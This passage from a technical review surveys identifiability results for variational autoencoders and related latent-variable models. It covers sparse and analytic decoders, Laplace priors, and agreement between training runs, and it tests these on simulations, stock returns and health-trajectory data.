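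Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, turned this argument into a method. For each image, their algorithm finds the nearest neighbours and fits a flat patch to them. An eigenvector calculation then aligns the patches into one set of coordinates, which equals the true latents up to a linear map, and ICA separates the latents. As the number of images grows, the method recovers each latent up to a one-to-one function. In one example, a white square moves across a black background. As with the round spot, the ELBO doesn't favour horizontal and vertical axes, but ICA can find them because the square's positions are uniformly distributed.

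Horan and colleagues measured success with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which requires data with known latents. The MCC is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true latents, after pairing them one-to-one so that the total is as high as possible. Perfect recovery up to order, scale and shift gives an MCC of 1.

The MCC can be well above 0 even when recovery is poor. Rotating two independent latents of equal variance by 45 degrees gives an MCC of 0.71, and a random rotation of 15 such latents gives about 0.5. If the learned coordinates are linear mixtures of m independent latents, each coordinate's squared correlations with the latents sum to 1. The average absolute correlation is then at least 1/m, and so is the MCC. A score below 1/m means that the relation isn't linear.

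The main experiment used eight sets of realistic images from a generative network, each with two factors drawn from uniform distributions. For pictures of a cat that varied in pose and fur colour, the method reached an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.39 for a baseline autoencoder. Because that score is below 0.5, the autoencoder had bent the latent space as well as rotated it. The method succeeded on all eight sets, while the baseline autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis, though Horan and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively.

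They also cite a theorem that any smooth surface of data has coordinates that come arbitrarily close to satisfying local isometry. Distance-preserving coordinates are therefore easy to find, and the substantive assumption is that the real factors are those coordinates, up to linear mixing and separate rescaling of each factor. This is plausible for positions and poses, but for severity and age it would mean that, after suitable rescaling, a given change in severity alters the record by the same amount at every age.

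### Latents with separate effects

In many data sets, each observed variable depends on only a few latents. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of genes, each of which takes part in a few biological processes. For each observed variable, the paper's sparse VAE learns a mask that switches off most of the latents before the decoder acts.

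The theorem requires every latent to have at least two anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on that latent alone, and the two must depend on it through the same function. If the analyst knows the anchors, the proof is short. Let x₁ be an anchor for severity. Its noise-free value is a function of z₁ in one model and of z′₁ in the other, so z′₁ is a function of z₁ and can't mix in age. The latents are identifiable up to order and a separate function of each one, even if they are correlated and all Gaussian.

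The analyst doesn't have to know the anchors in advance. Two anchors for the same latent have identical covariances with every other observed variable, so their rows in the covariance matrix match. Under further conditions on the other variables, only anchors have matching rows. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) strengthens the proof by showing that the correlation matrix determines both the anchors and the number of latents, if no two non-anchor variables produce the same pattern.

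Moran and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated observations of seven variables, generated from two latents with a correlation of 0.6. They gave a sparse VAE and an ordinary VAE five latents each. The sparse VAE switched off the three extra latents and recovered the other two, while the ordinary VAE recovered one fairly well and missed the other. The approach suits genes or words, where a column of the data always means the same thing, but not photographs, where any pixel may show any object.

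Other theorems assume that the decoder's Jacobian is sparse, and its zeros can differ from one observation to the next. In the linear example, the original decoder has two non-zero partial derivatives and the rotated one has four, so a penalty on the sum of their absolute values (3 against 4.24) selects the original. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives several results of this kind from common principles. These results cover images in which every object affects its own pixels, and decoders that add up separately generated parts. A factor may have several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object, but it must not divide into parts that satisfy the same condition.

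Sparsity is hard to defend if illness and ageing both affect every laboratory test. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows this if the latents affect the tests in sufficiently different proportions. Nguyen and Fu train an autoencoder that must reconstruct the data exactly, and they require the absolute partial derivatives of each observed variable with respect to the latents to sum to at most a fixed constant. Under these constraints, training maximises the average of log det(JᵀJ), where J is the decoder's Jacobian. This quantity is large if the latents have strong effects in very different directions.

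An example with eight observed variables and two latents shows why this excludes rotations. The variables have partial derivatives ±(0.9, 0.1), ±(0.9, −0.1), ±(0.1, 0.9) and ±(0.1, −0.9), so each depends on both latents, and the absolute values of its derivatives add up to 1. If the latents rotate by 45 degrees, (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.57, 0.71), which adds up to 1.27, and the other sums rise equally. Every derivative in the rotated model must then shrink to meet the limit of 1, which lowers det(JᵀJ) from 10.8 to 4.1.

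Formally, the vectors of partial derivatives must spread widely enough inside a diamond-shaped region around zero. This requires at least twice as many observed variables as latents, and each latent must strongly raise at least one variable and strongly lower another. More observed variables make the condition easier to satisfy. The argument doesn't use the prior, so the latents can depend on one another in any way. The latents are identified up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

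### Gradients of convex functions and polynomials

If the prior is fixed and there are as many latents as observed variables, requiring the decoder to be the gradient of a convex function removes all ambiguity. By Brenier's theorem, a classical result in optimal transport, exactly one such gradient maps a given prior with a density to a given data distribution, if both have finite variance. Of all the maps that do so, it moves points by the smallest average squared distance. Its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

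In the linear example, diag(2, 1) meets this condition and moves the latents by an average squared distance of 1. The rotated matrix is not symmetric and moves them by 2.76. The restriction therefore identifies the latents exactly, even under a standard normal prior. But symmetry requires the first latent to affect the second observed variable exactly as the second latent affects the first observed variable, and there is rarely a reason to believe this. If the rotated decoder had generated the data, the method would return the wrong latents, as an ordinary VAE would.

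Wang, Blei and Cunningham use gradients of convex functions for a different purpose, to build decoders whose output always depends on every latent, which prevents posterior collapse. They chain these maps together, which loses the uniqueness because a product of two symmetric matrices need not be symmetric. A chain of two can reproduce the linear example's decoder with its latents rotated by any angle up to 19 degrees.

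Assuming a polynomial decoder can leave only affine ambiguity in the latents. Suppose every observed variable is a polynomial of degree at most p in the latents z, with p known, and every monomial in z of degree at most p (such as z₁ or z₁z₂²) is a linear combination of the observed variables. In a rival model of the same kind with latents z′, each z′ⱼ and its p-th power are also linear combinations of the observed variables, so both are polynomials of degree at most p in z. If z′ⱼ had degree 2 or more in z, its p-th power would have degree at least 2p, which is too high. So z′ⱼ has degree 1, and the two sets of latents differ by an affine map.

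This works for any prior that covers an open region of the latent space. It requires at least as many observed variables as monomials, which is 286 for ten latents and degree 3. The degree must be limited because polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous decoder on a bounded region, including decoders that produce the same data distribution from different latents.

### Smooth decoders and priors with kinks

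Kivva and colleagues combine a smooth prior with a decoder that has kinks. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, combine a smooth decoder with a prior that has kinks. They assume that the decoder and its inverse are analytic, as the Gaussian mixture densities were in the earlier proof. Networks with tanh, softplus or GELU activations are analytic, while ReLU networks are not. They also assume that the latents are independent and share one known density, whose logarithm consists of finitely many analytic pieces and changes slope abruptly where they meet. The main example is the Laplace distribution, with density ½ exp(−|z|), whose logarithm has slope 1 below zero and −1 above.

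The proof compares the true model with a rival through the map h between their latents. Both models have the same prior, so h must preserve it. For two Laplace latents, the change-of-variables formula gives

|h₁(z)| + |h₂(z)| − |z₁| − |z₂| = log |det J_h(z)|

The right side is analytic because h is, so the kinks on the left must cancel.

1. The term |z₁| has a kink along the whole line z₁ = 0. Only |h₁| or |h₂| can cancel it, and they have kinks only where h₁ or h₂ is zero. One of them, say h₁, must therefore be zero along that line.
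2. It follows that h₁(z) = z₁ r(z), for some analytic function r that is never zero.
3. The combination |h₁| − |z₁| equals |z₁| (|r| − 1), which must be analytic across the line. But it equals z₁(|r| − 1) on one side and −z₁(|r| − 1) on the other, and a single analytic function can match both only if |r| = 1 everywhere.

So h₁ is z₁ or −z₁, and the same argument applies to z₂, which makes the latents identifiable up to order and sign. For densities that are symmetric about another point, reversing a latent also shifts it. If the real latents have different scales, the decoder accounts for those scales.

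The rival in the impossibility theorem fails this test because it passes each latent through its own distribution function. For a Laplace latent, the second derivative of that function jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 at zero, so the rival decoder is not analytic. A uniform prior does not rule out analytic rivals, because its density jumps at the ends of the interval but has no kink inside. The curved rival for two uniform latents in the earlier example is analytic. Manring and Huang prove that their result needs both the kinks and the analytic decoder.

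### How well the kinks work in simulations

Manring and Huang tested the theorem with normalizing flows, whose invertible layers let training use the exact likelihood without an encoder. They drew independent latents and mixed them in two ways. The first multiplies the latents by a random matrix and then applies a wavy function to each coordinate, and the second passes them through a three-layer network with softplus activations. They generated five data sets for each setting.

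In the first experiment, the latents and the model's prior were Laplace, with 10,000 observations, and only the flow's activation function varied. With five latents, the average MCCs were:

| Activation function | Analytic | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | yes | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| sigmoid | yes | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| softplus | yes | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| leaky hard tanh | no | 0.43 | 0.58 |
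| leaky ReLU | no | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The direction of the gap matches the theorem's prediction, but its size probably has other causes too. A linear mixture of five latents would score at least 0.2, so the leaky ReLU flows did worse than simply mixing the latents linearly. Both mixtures are analytic, so the flows with kinks could only approximate them, and a poor fit may explain part of their low scores.

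The second experiment is a cleaner test. The flow always used tanh, and the distribution of the latents varied, with the model's prior changed to match. There were 5,000 observations. The MCCs for the first mixture were:

| Distribution of the latents | Identifiable by the theorem | 15 latents | 25 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| mixture of two Laplace distributions | yes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
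| Gaussian | no | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| gamma | no | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| triangular | yes | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Laplace cut off at −2 and 2 | yes | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The Gaussian models scored about what a random rotation would, and the Laplace models came close to full recovery even with 25 latents. The last two rows contradict a simple reading of the theorem, since the flows did no better than with Gaussian latents even though both distributions have a kink.

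Manring and Huang expected this failure. On a bounded region, an analytic network can approximate a function with kinks as closely as one likes, including the rival from the impossibility theorem. Requiring an analytic network therefore excludes the rival but not close approximations of it. Manring and Huang add that the problem doesn't arise for the full, unbounded Laplace distribution. But with 15 standard Laplace latents, more than 99.9% of observations have every latent between −10 and 10, so a network that approximated the rival in that region would fit almost as well. Approximation theory alone doesn't explain why the Laplace models succeeded. The bounded models also had an extra tanh in their last layer to keep the latents within range, which may have made training harder.

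### The assumptions side by side

All the results in the table assume that the real process belongs to the stated family. The result in the first row also requires a label for every observation, while the others use only x.

| Prior | Decoder | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| independent Gaussian latents given a label; means and variances vary enough over at least 2m + 1 label values | injective | order, scale and shift |
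| Gaussian mixture | piecewise affine, continuous and injective | an affine map; only order, scale and shift if the clusters have diagonal covariances with distinct variance ratios |
| independent, at most one Gaussian latent | preserves angles; three or more latents | order, signs, shift and one common scale |
| independent, non-Gaussian | preserves small distances | order, signs and shift |
| Gaussian, possibly correlated | sparse, with two anchor features for each latent | order and a separate function of each latent |
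| any, including dependent latents | sufficiently diverse influences | order and a separate function of each latent |
| known, with a density | gradient of a convex function; as many observed variables as latents | none |
| any that covers an open region | polynomial of known degree that reveals every monomial | an affine map |
| independent latents with one known density that has kinks, such as Laplace | analytic, with an analytic inverse | order and signs, with a shift for some densities |

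## What the theorems say about trained networks

Each result in the table above concerns two models that give exactly the same distribution of x. Trained VAEs never meet this condition, because the data are finite, the real process probably lies outside the chosen family, and training maximises the ELBO instead of the likelihood. Several experiments and a few newer theorems give some idea of how much of each guarantee still holds in practice.

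### Agreement between training runs

Kivva and colleagues began with models so small that they could compute the likelihood directly, without an encoder. In each of 50 simulations they drew a prior with two or three clusters on a single latent and a decoder with two ReLU units, then searched a grid of parameter values for the highest likelihood. The true parameters scored highest in every simulation, tied only with affine versions of the same model or with models that differed in a parameter that had no effect, such as the centre of a cluster with zero weight. This held even when the fitted family had an extra cluster or unit.

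The experiments did not test whether the decoders were weakly injective. Two ReLU units can compute |z| exactly, and with that decoder, priors that are not related by any affine map can produce the same data distribution. The 50 random draws evidently missed such cases. Even in these tiny models, the likelihood often had several local peaks, and an optimiser can stop at the wrong one.

For larger networks, the researchers compared training runs. They trained VaDE, a VAE with a Gaussian mixture prior, five times on 5,000 points from a pinwheel-shaped data set with three clusters, and five times on each of three data sets whose points lie uniformly on random parallelograms. They also trained MFCVAE, a related model with 25 clusters and five latents, on MNIST ten times from different starting weights. For each pair of runs, they calculated the MCC between the two sets of latents before and after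 applying the affine map that best aligned them. They fitted the map on half of the data and scored it on the other half.

| Data | Model | Latents | MCC before alignment | MCC after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel | VaDE | 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Parallelograms (three sets) | VaDE | 2 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.99 |
| MNIST (three architectures) | MFCVAE | 5 | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| MNIST with digit labels | iVAE | 5 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

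In the appendix of their paper, the strong MCC is the score before alignment and the weak MCC is the score after it. The main text reports a weak MCC of 0.87 and a strong MCC of 1.0 for the pinwheel data. These values must have been swapped, because the best affine alignment should raise the agreement.

The scores after alignment match what the affine theorem predicts. The scores before alignment are about the same as those from randomly rotating the latent space between runs, which average 0.90 for two independent latents of equal variance and about 0.7 for five. So the latent spaces matched across runs as a whole, but their axes hardly matched at all. The third latent of one MNIST model, for example, would probably not represent the same quantity in the next. Digit labels did not help, although iVAE's theorem relies on them.

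The two-dimensional tests are also easier to pass than they look, because the data are two-dimensional too. Encoders that did little more than stretch or rotate the data would agree after alignment.

The affine theorem concerns the prior, and Kivva and colleagues also compared the fitted priors. Their measure is 0 when an affine map makes two mixtures identical and about 1.4 when the mixtures have no overlap. It averaged 0.11 on the pinwheel data and 0.15 and 0.12 on two of the parallelogram sets, but 0.58 on the other, where the latents themselves had an MCC of 0.99. Their method aligns the cluster centres, but in a plane an affine map can carry any three centres that are not in a line onto any other three, so matching centres are not evidence that the priors agree. The 0.58 comes from differences in the shapes or weights of the clusters, perhaps because a uniform parallelogram is not a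 Gaussian cluster.

Earlier, *I Don't Need u* (Willetts and Paige, 2021) compared VaDE with iVAE on MNIST and two colour image datasets. It too found that models with clustered latent spaces gave consistent results without labels.

Separate training runs can agree with each other and still recover the wrong latents. If the rotated linear decoder had generated the data, every run of an ordinary VAE would return the original model's latents. The MCC would be 1 between runs but 0.71 with the true latents. Affine alignment would correct this error, but it would not remove the spurious clusters that a mixture model can find when the data actually come from a single Gaussian latent and a curved decoder.

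Disagreement between training runs is more informative than agreement, because if two runs fit equally well and differ by more than the theorem allows, at least one has the wrong latents.

### When the real process lies outside the family

Kivva and colleagues present the flexibility of their model as an advantage. A mixture with enough clusters, or a large enough ReLU network, can approximate any distribution, so the assumptions don't reduce expressive power. Manring and Huang see this flexibility as a limitation, because a family that can approximate any generating process can also approximate the alternatives that the theorem excludes. They see the same limitation in their own theorem when the latents are bounded.

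In the one-dimensional example with clusters of 30% and 70%, a ReLU decoder with a standard normal latent can fit the data almost as well as the two-cluster model. A standard normal latent reproduces the data exactly through a curved decoder, and a ReLU decoder can approximate that curve with about 60 straight pieces of width 0.1 over the latent range from −3 to 3. The two-cluster model then fits better by about 0.0002 nats per observation, or 2 nats over 10,000 observations. Halving the width of the pieces divides that advantage by four.

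A decoder with 60 pieces is far more complicated than one with two. Kivva and colleagues argue that a simple mixture with a simple decoder is preferable for clustered data and that training can probably learn it more reliably. This advice is reasonable, but it rests on a preference for simplicity that the theorem doesn't support. If the real process has one latent cluster and a curved decoder, that preference leads to the wrong model.

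Manring and Huang conclude that a practitioner "must know something substantive about the generating function". Kivva and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing models from estimators. A ReLU network with a mixture prior describes what the analyst fits, but it may not realistically describe how the data arose.

#### Stock returns

Manring and Huang tested both kinds of assumption on the daily returns of 15 companies from January 1999 to August 2026. The true latents are unknown, so they trained each model from ten random seeds and averaged the MCC over the 45 pairs of runs. For normalizing flows with smooth tanh activations, the average MCC was 0.87 with a Laplace prior, 0.52 with a normal prior, 0.49 with a gamma prior and 0.45 with an exponential prior. To represent the approach of Kivva and colleagues, they used a piecewise affine flow in which each latent had its own mixture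 of two Gaussians. Its average MCC was 0.48, slightly lower than random rotations of 15 latents would give.

They say that this does not disprove the mixture theorem but shows that the returns violate its assumptions. The evidence doesn't establish that, because poor agreement can also mean that the optimiser stopped at different local peaks, or that some 7,000 trading days are too few to separate models that fit almost equally well. Piecewise affine flows had also done badly in the simulations.

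A score of 0.87 shows that training with this prior and this network gives similar answers across runs. It does not show that 15 independent Laplace variables drive the stock market. A more direct way to find out which prior suits the returns would be to compare how well the models predict unseen returns.

#### Health trajectories

Applied models often depart from the theorems' assumptions in several ways at once. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* uses a VAE to sort patients into classes by the course of their health. The VAE has a curved ELU decoder and learns its noise variance. In the simulations, the decoder also widens from 3 latents to 256 units and then narrows to 50 outputs, so the result that makes most leaky ReLU networks injective does not apply. All the classes share one latent covariance matrix, so every variance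 ratio is 1 and the condition that would separate the individual latents fails whatever the decoder.

The researchers simulated 500 patients in three classes, each with about 20 visits, and generated the informative measurements with a fixed tanh network. They then refitted the model with different decoder activations. When visits were missing at random, the MCC with the true latents after affine alignment was 0.86 for ELU and 0.87 for tanh, against 0.84 and 0.87 for two piecewise affine activations. The pattern was similar when missing visits depended on earlier measurements. Recovery of the classes also hardly changed. All four versions scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true classes and about 0 for a random grouping.

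When the researchers removed the term that lets each patient deviate from the typical course of the class, the index fell from 0.90 to 0.29. The simulated patients did deviate in this way, so matching the assumption about the latent variables to the process that generated the data mattered far more than meeting the theorem's condition on the activation. The refits kept the learned noise variance and the narrowing layers, so they do not show whether those departures from the theorem's conditions are equally harmless.

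The theorems also assume that noise is independent of the latents, but this can fail. For example, lung disease may affect how deeply a patient breathes in, which affects a chest X-ray. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) bounds the resulting error in the latents, measured up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map. The bound is proportional to the size of the violation and inversely proportional to how strongly the latents change part of the observation, so it is loose for a latent with faint effects.

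### How much data a near-tie requires

Exact identifiability theorems compare models with equal data distributions, but a model trained on finite data generally matches the true distribution only approximately. Wu proves a version of the mixture theorem for models whose data distributions are close but not equal. The conditions on clusters and decoder pieces must hold with a margin, the latents must have a standard scale, and the models must not exceed a fixed complexity. As the distance between the two data distributions shrinks to zero, the decoders and the latent distributions also converge, up to one rotation or reflection that is the same for both. The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot be used to calculate a sample size, and it does not cover models with zero margin.

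Wu calculated sample sizes for one family of one-dimensional models. The models differ only in the margin by which the prior lacks an affine symmetry, the property that let the sign-flip decoder go undetected. A likelihood-ratio test needs 29 observations to tell the true decoder from a competitor when the margin is 0.64, and 29,211 when it is 0.02. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin.

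The sign-flip example behaves the same way. If its two clusters have unequal weights, the evidence for the true model over the rival grows a little with each observation. The table shows how many observations it takes on average to gain 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1.

| Cluster weights | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | about 400 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | about 1,600 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | about 40,000 |
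| 0.50 and 0.50 | no number is enough |

With 5,000 records, a hospital could settle the question if the weights were 0.55 and 0.45 but not if they were 0.51 and 0.49, although both models are identifiable.

Wu suggests calculating the margins of a trained model, since maximizing the ELBO does not enforce any of the conditions. A small margin would indicate that a very different decoder may fit almost as well. A large margin would be less informative, because the fitted model can have well-separated clusters even when the real process has none.

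Some sample-size theory exists for models with an observed auxiliary variable, but it covers a different training method. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studies contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from mismatched ones. The derived sample size grows in proportion to the number of latents and shrinks as the auxiliary variable becomes more informative. Halving the error, defined as 1 minus the MCC, takes four times as much data.

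The trained networks did not improve with more data at the predicted rate. Jiang tried 15 configurations, and the first to improve at all had an error proportional to n^−0.0014 instead of n^−0.5. At that rate, a hundred times as much data would reduce the error by less than 1% instead of by 90%. Jiang attributes this to the optimisation, not the theory. Whatever the cause, the formula does not show how much data a real network needs.

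### Many binary measurements

When two models imply exactly the same data distribution, collecting more observations cannot distinguish them, but measuring more variables per observation can make the difference between them negligible. Cui and Xu prove asymptotic identifiability in this sense for p yes-or-no questions with a free latent distribution.

Exact identifiability fails because p yes/no questions have only 2ᵖ possible patterns of answers. The data distribution is therefore just 2ᵖ probabilities, while the latent distribution is a whole curve that can change in many ways without altering any of them. In one example, a single latent has a normal distribution, and the intercept of one question is raised slightly, making "yes" slightly more likely for everyone. The normal curve can then be reshaped between −1 and 1 so that every pattern keeps its original probability. The new curve can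 also keep the same mean, variance and any finite list of higher moments, so assumptions about those moments do not help.

The number of latents is also ambiguous. A model with an extra latent that has little influence gives exactly the same distribution of answers as a model that lacks this latent and has a slightly different latent distribution. An analyst therefore has to choose the number of latents in advance.

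The ambiguity is small when there are many questions. The intercepts of two equivalent models, and the products of their coefficients, can differ by at most

C exp( −c (log p)² )

for some constants C and c that do not depend on p. Cui and Xu give no values for them. If C were 1 and c were 0.5, the bound would be 0.07 for 10 questions and 0.000025 for 100. The reason is that a long list of answers almost determines each person's latents. The latent distribution then has little freedom to compensate for a change in the questions.

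The bound applies to a VAE for binary data with a one-layer decoder and a learned prior. After a rotation aligns them, the decoders of two equivalent models differ by an amount of the same order within any bounded region of the latent space. The latent distribution is less well determined. Its ambiguity is of order 1/√p, where p is the number of questions, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many questions.

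Ordinary estimation can therefore work without exact identifiability. An estimator may converge to an equivalent model instead of the true one, but the distance between them shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. Standard confidence intervals for the parameters stay valid if that distance is small compared with the standard error.

The result requires the questions to be conditionally independent given the latents. Near-duplicate measurements, like the copied proxies in Rissanen and Marttinen's experiments, violate this assumption. Together, the questions must also depend on every latent direction, and this dependence must not weaken as p grows.

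### The ELBO is not the likelihood

The identifiability theorems concern the likelihood, while VAEs maximize the ELBO, a lower bound on it. Kivva and colleagues call this an important limitation, and Manring and Huang leave the effect of the gap to future work. Manring and Huang's simulations and stock-return tests used flows, which have no such gap. They also trained a VAE with a Laplace prior and 128 latents on photographs of celebrities, and several of its latents had a clear interpretation. The true latents are unknown, however, so this is only weak evidence that the VAE recovered them.

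A small change to the linear example shows how much the gap can matter. Let the rotated decoder be the true one, and let each latent be an equal mixture of N(−0.55, 0.7) and N(0.55, 0.7), which has mean 0 and variance about 1 and looks much like a standard normal. Because the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, the likelihood identifies them up to order and scale.

Consider a wrong model that has a standard normal prior and the original, unrotated decoder, so that each of its latents is an equal blend of the two true ones. Because the mixture is so nearly normal, the wrong model's log-likelihood is at most about 0.002 nats per observation below the true model's. With a diagonal encoder, however, the true model's ELBO is about 0.10 nats per observation below its log-likelihood, as in the original example, while the wrong model's ELBO equals its log-likelihood. Over 10,000 records, the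 true model's log-likelihood is higher by up to 19 nats, but its ELBO is lower by about 1,000. Collecting more records widens this ELBO gap, whereas a more flexible encoder would remove the wrong model's advantage.

VAEs with mixture priors often add another approximation when they estimate the probability that an observation belongs to each cluster. VaDE uses a formula for this that is optimal only if a certain KL divergence can reach zero. The paper on health trajectories repeats an earlier finding that it generally cannot. VaDE assigns each observation one set of cluster probabilities, but the correct probabilities depend on which latent value the encoder draws. The optimal single set is a normalised geometric mean of the correct probabilities, whereas VaDE uses their arithmetic mean. Its training therefore need not reach even the maximum of the ELBO.

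### Posterior collapse and the theorems

Wang and colleagues proved that latents collapse, meaning their posterior equals their prior, exactly when the likelihood does not depend on them. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior as p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). If p(x|z) is the same for every z, it equals p(x), and the posterior reduces to the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, p(x|z) equals p(x) for every z. The argument does not involve an encoder, so a better encoder cannot fix a collapse that is already present in the fitted likelihood.

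A weakly injective decoder rules out latent collapse, because some observations then come from only one latent value. A collapsed latent in a trained VAE is therefore a sign that the fitted decoder is outside the family that the mixture theorem covers. This may be appropriate. If the user allows ten latents and the data have one, the best-fitting model does not use the other nine, as happened with the large causal models of Rissanen and Marttinen.

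A latent can also be close to collapse while every condition of the theorem holds. Suppose the linear example has W = diag(2, 0.1) instead of diag(2, 1). The decoder is still injective, but the second latent now has a posterior variance of 0.99, compared with 1 under the prior. Even someone who knew the true posterior exactly would learn almost nothing about that latent from a patient's record. A model without that latent would fit nearly as well, and the true model would gain only about 3 nats over it across 120,000 records.
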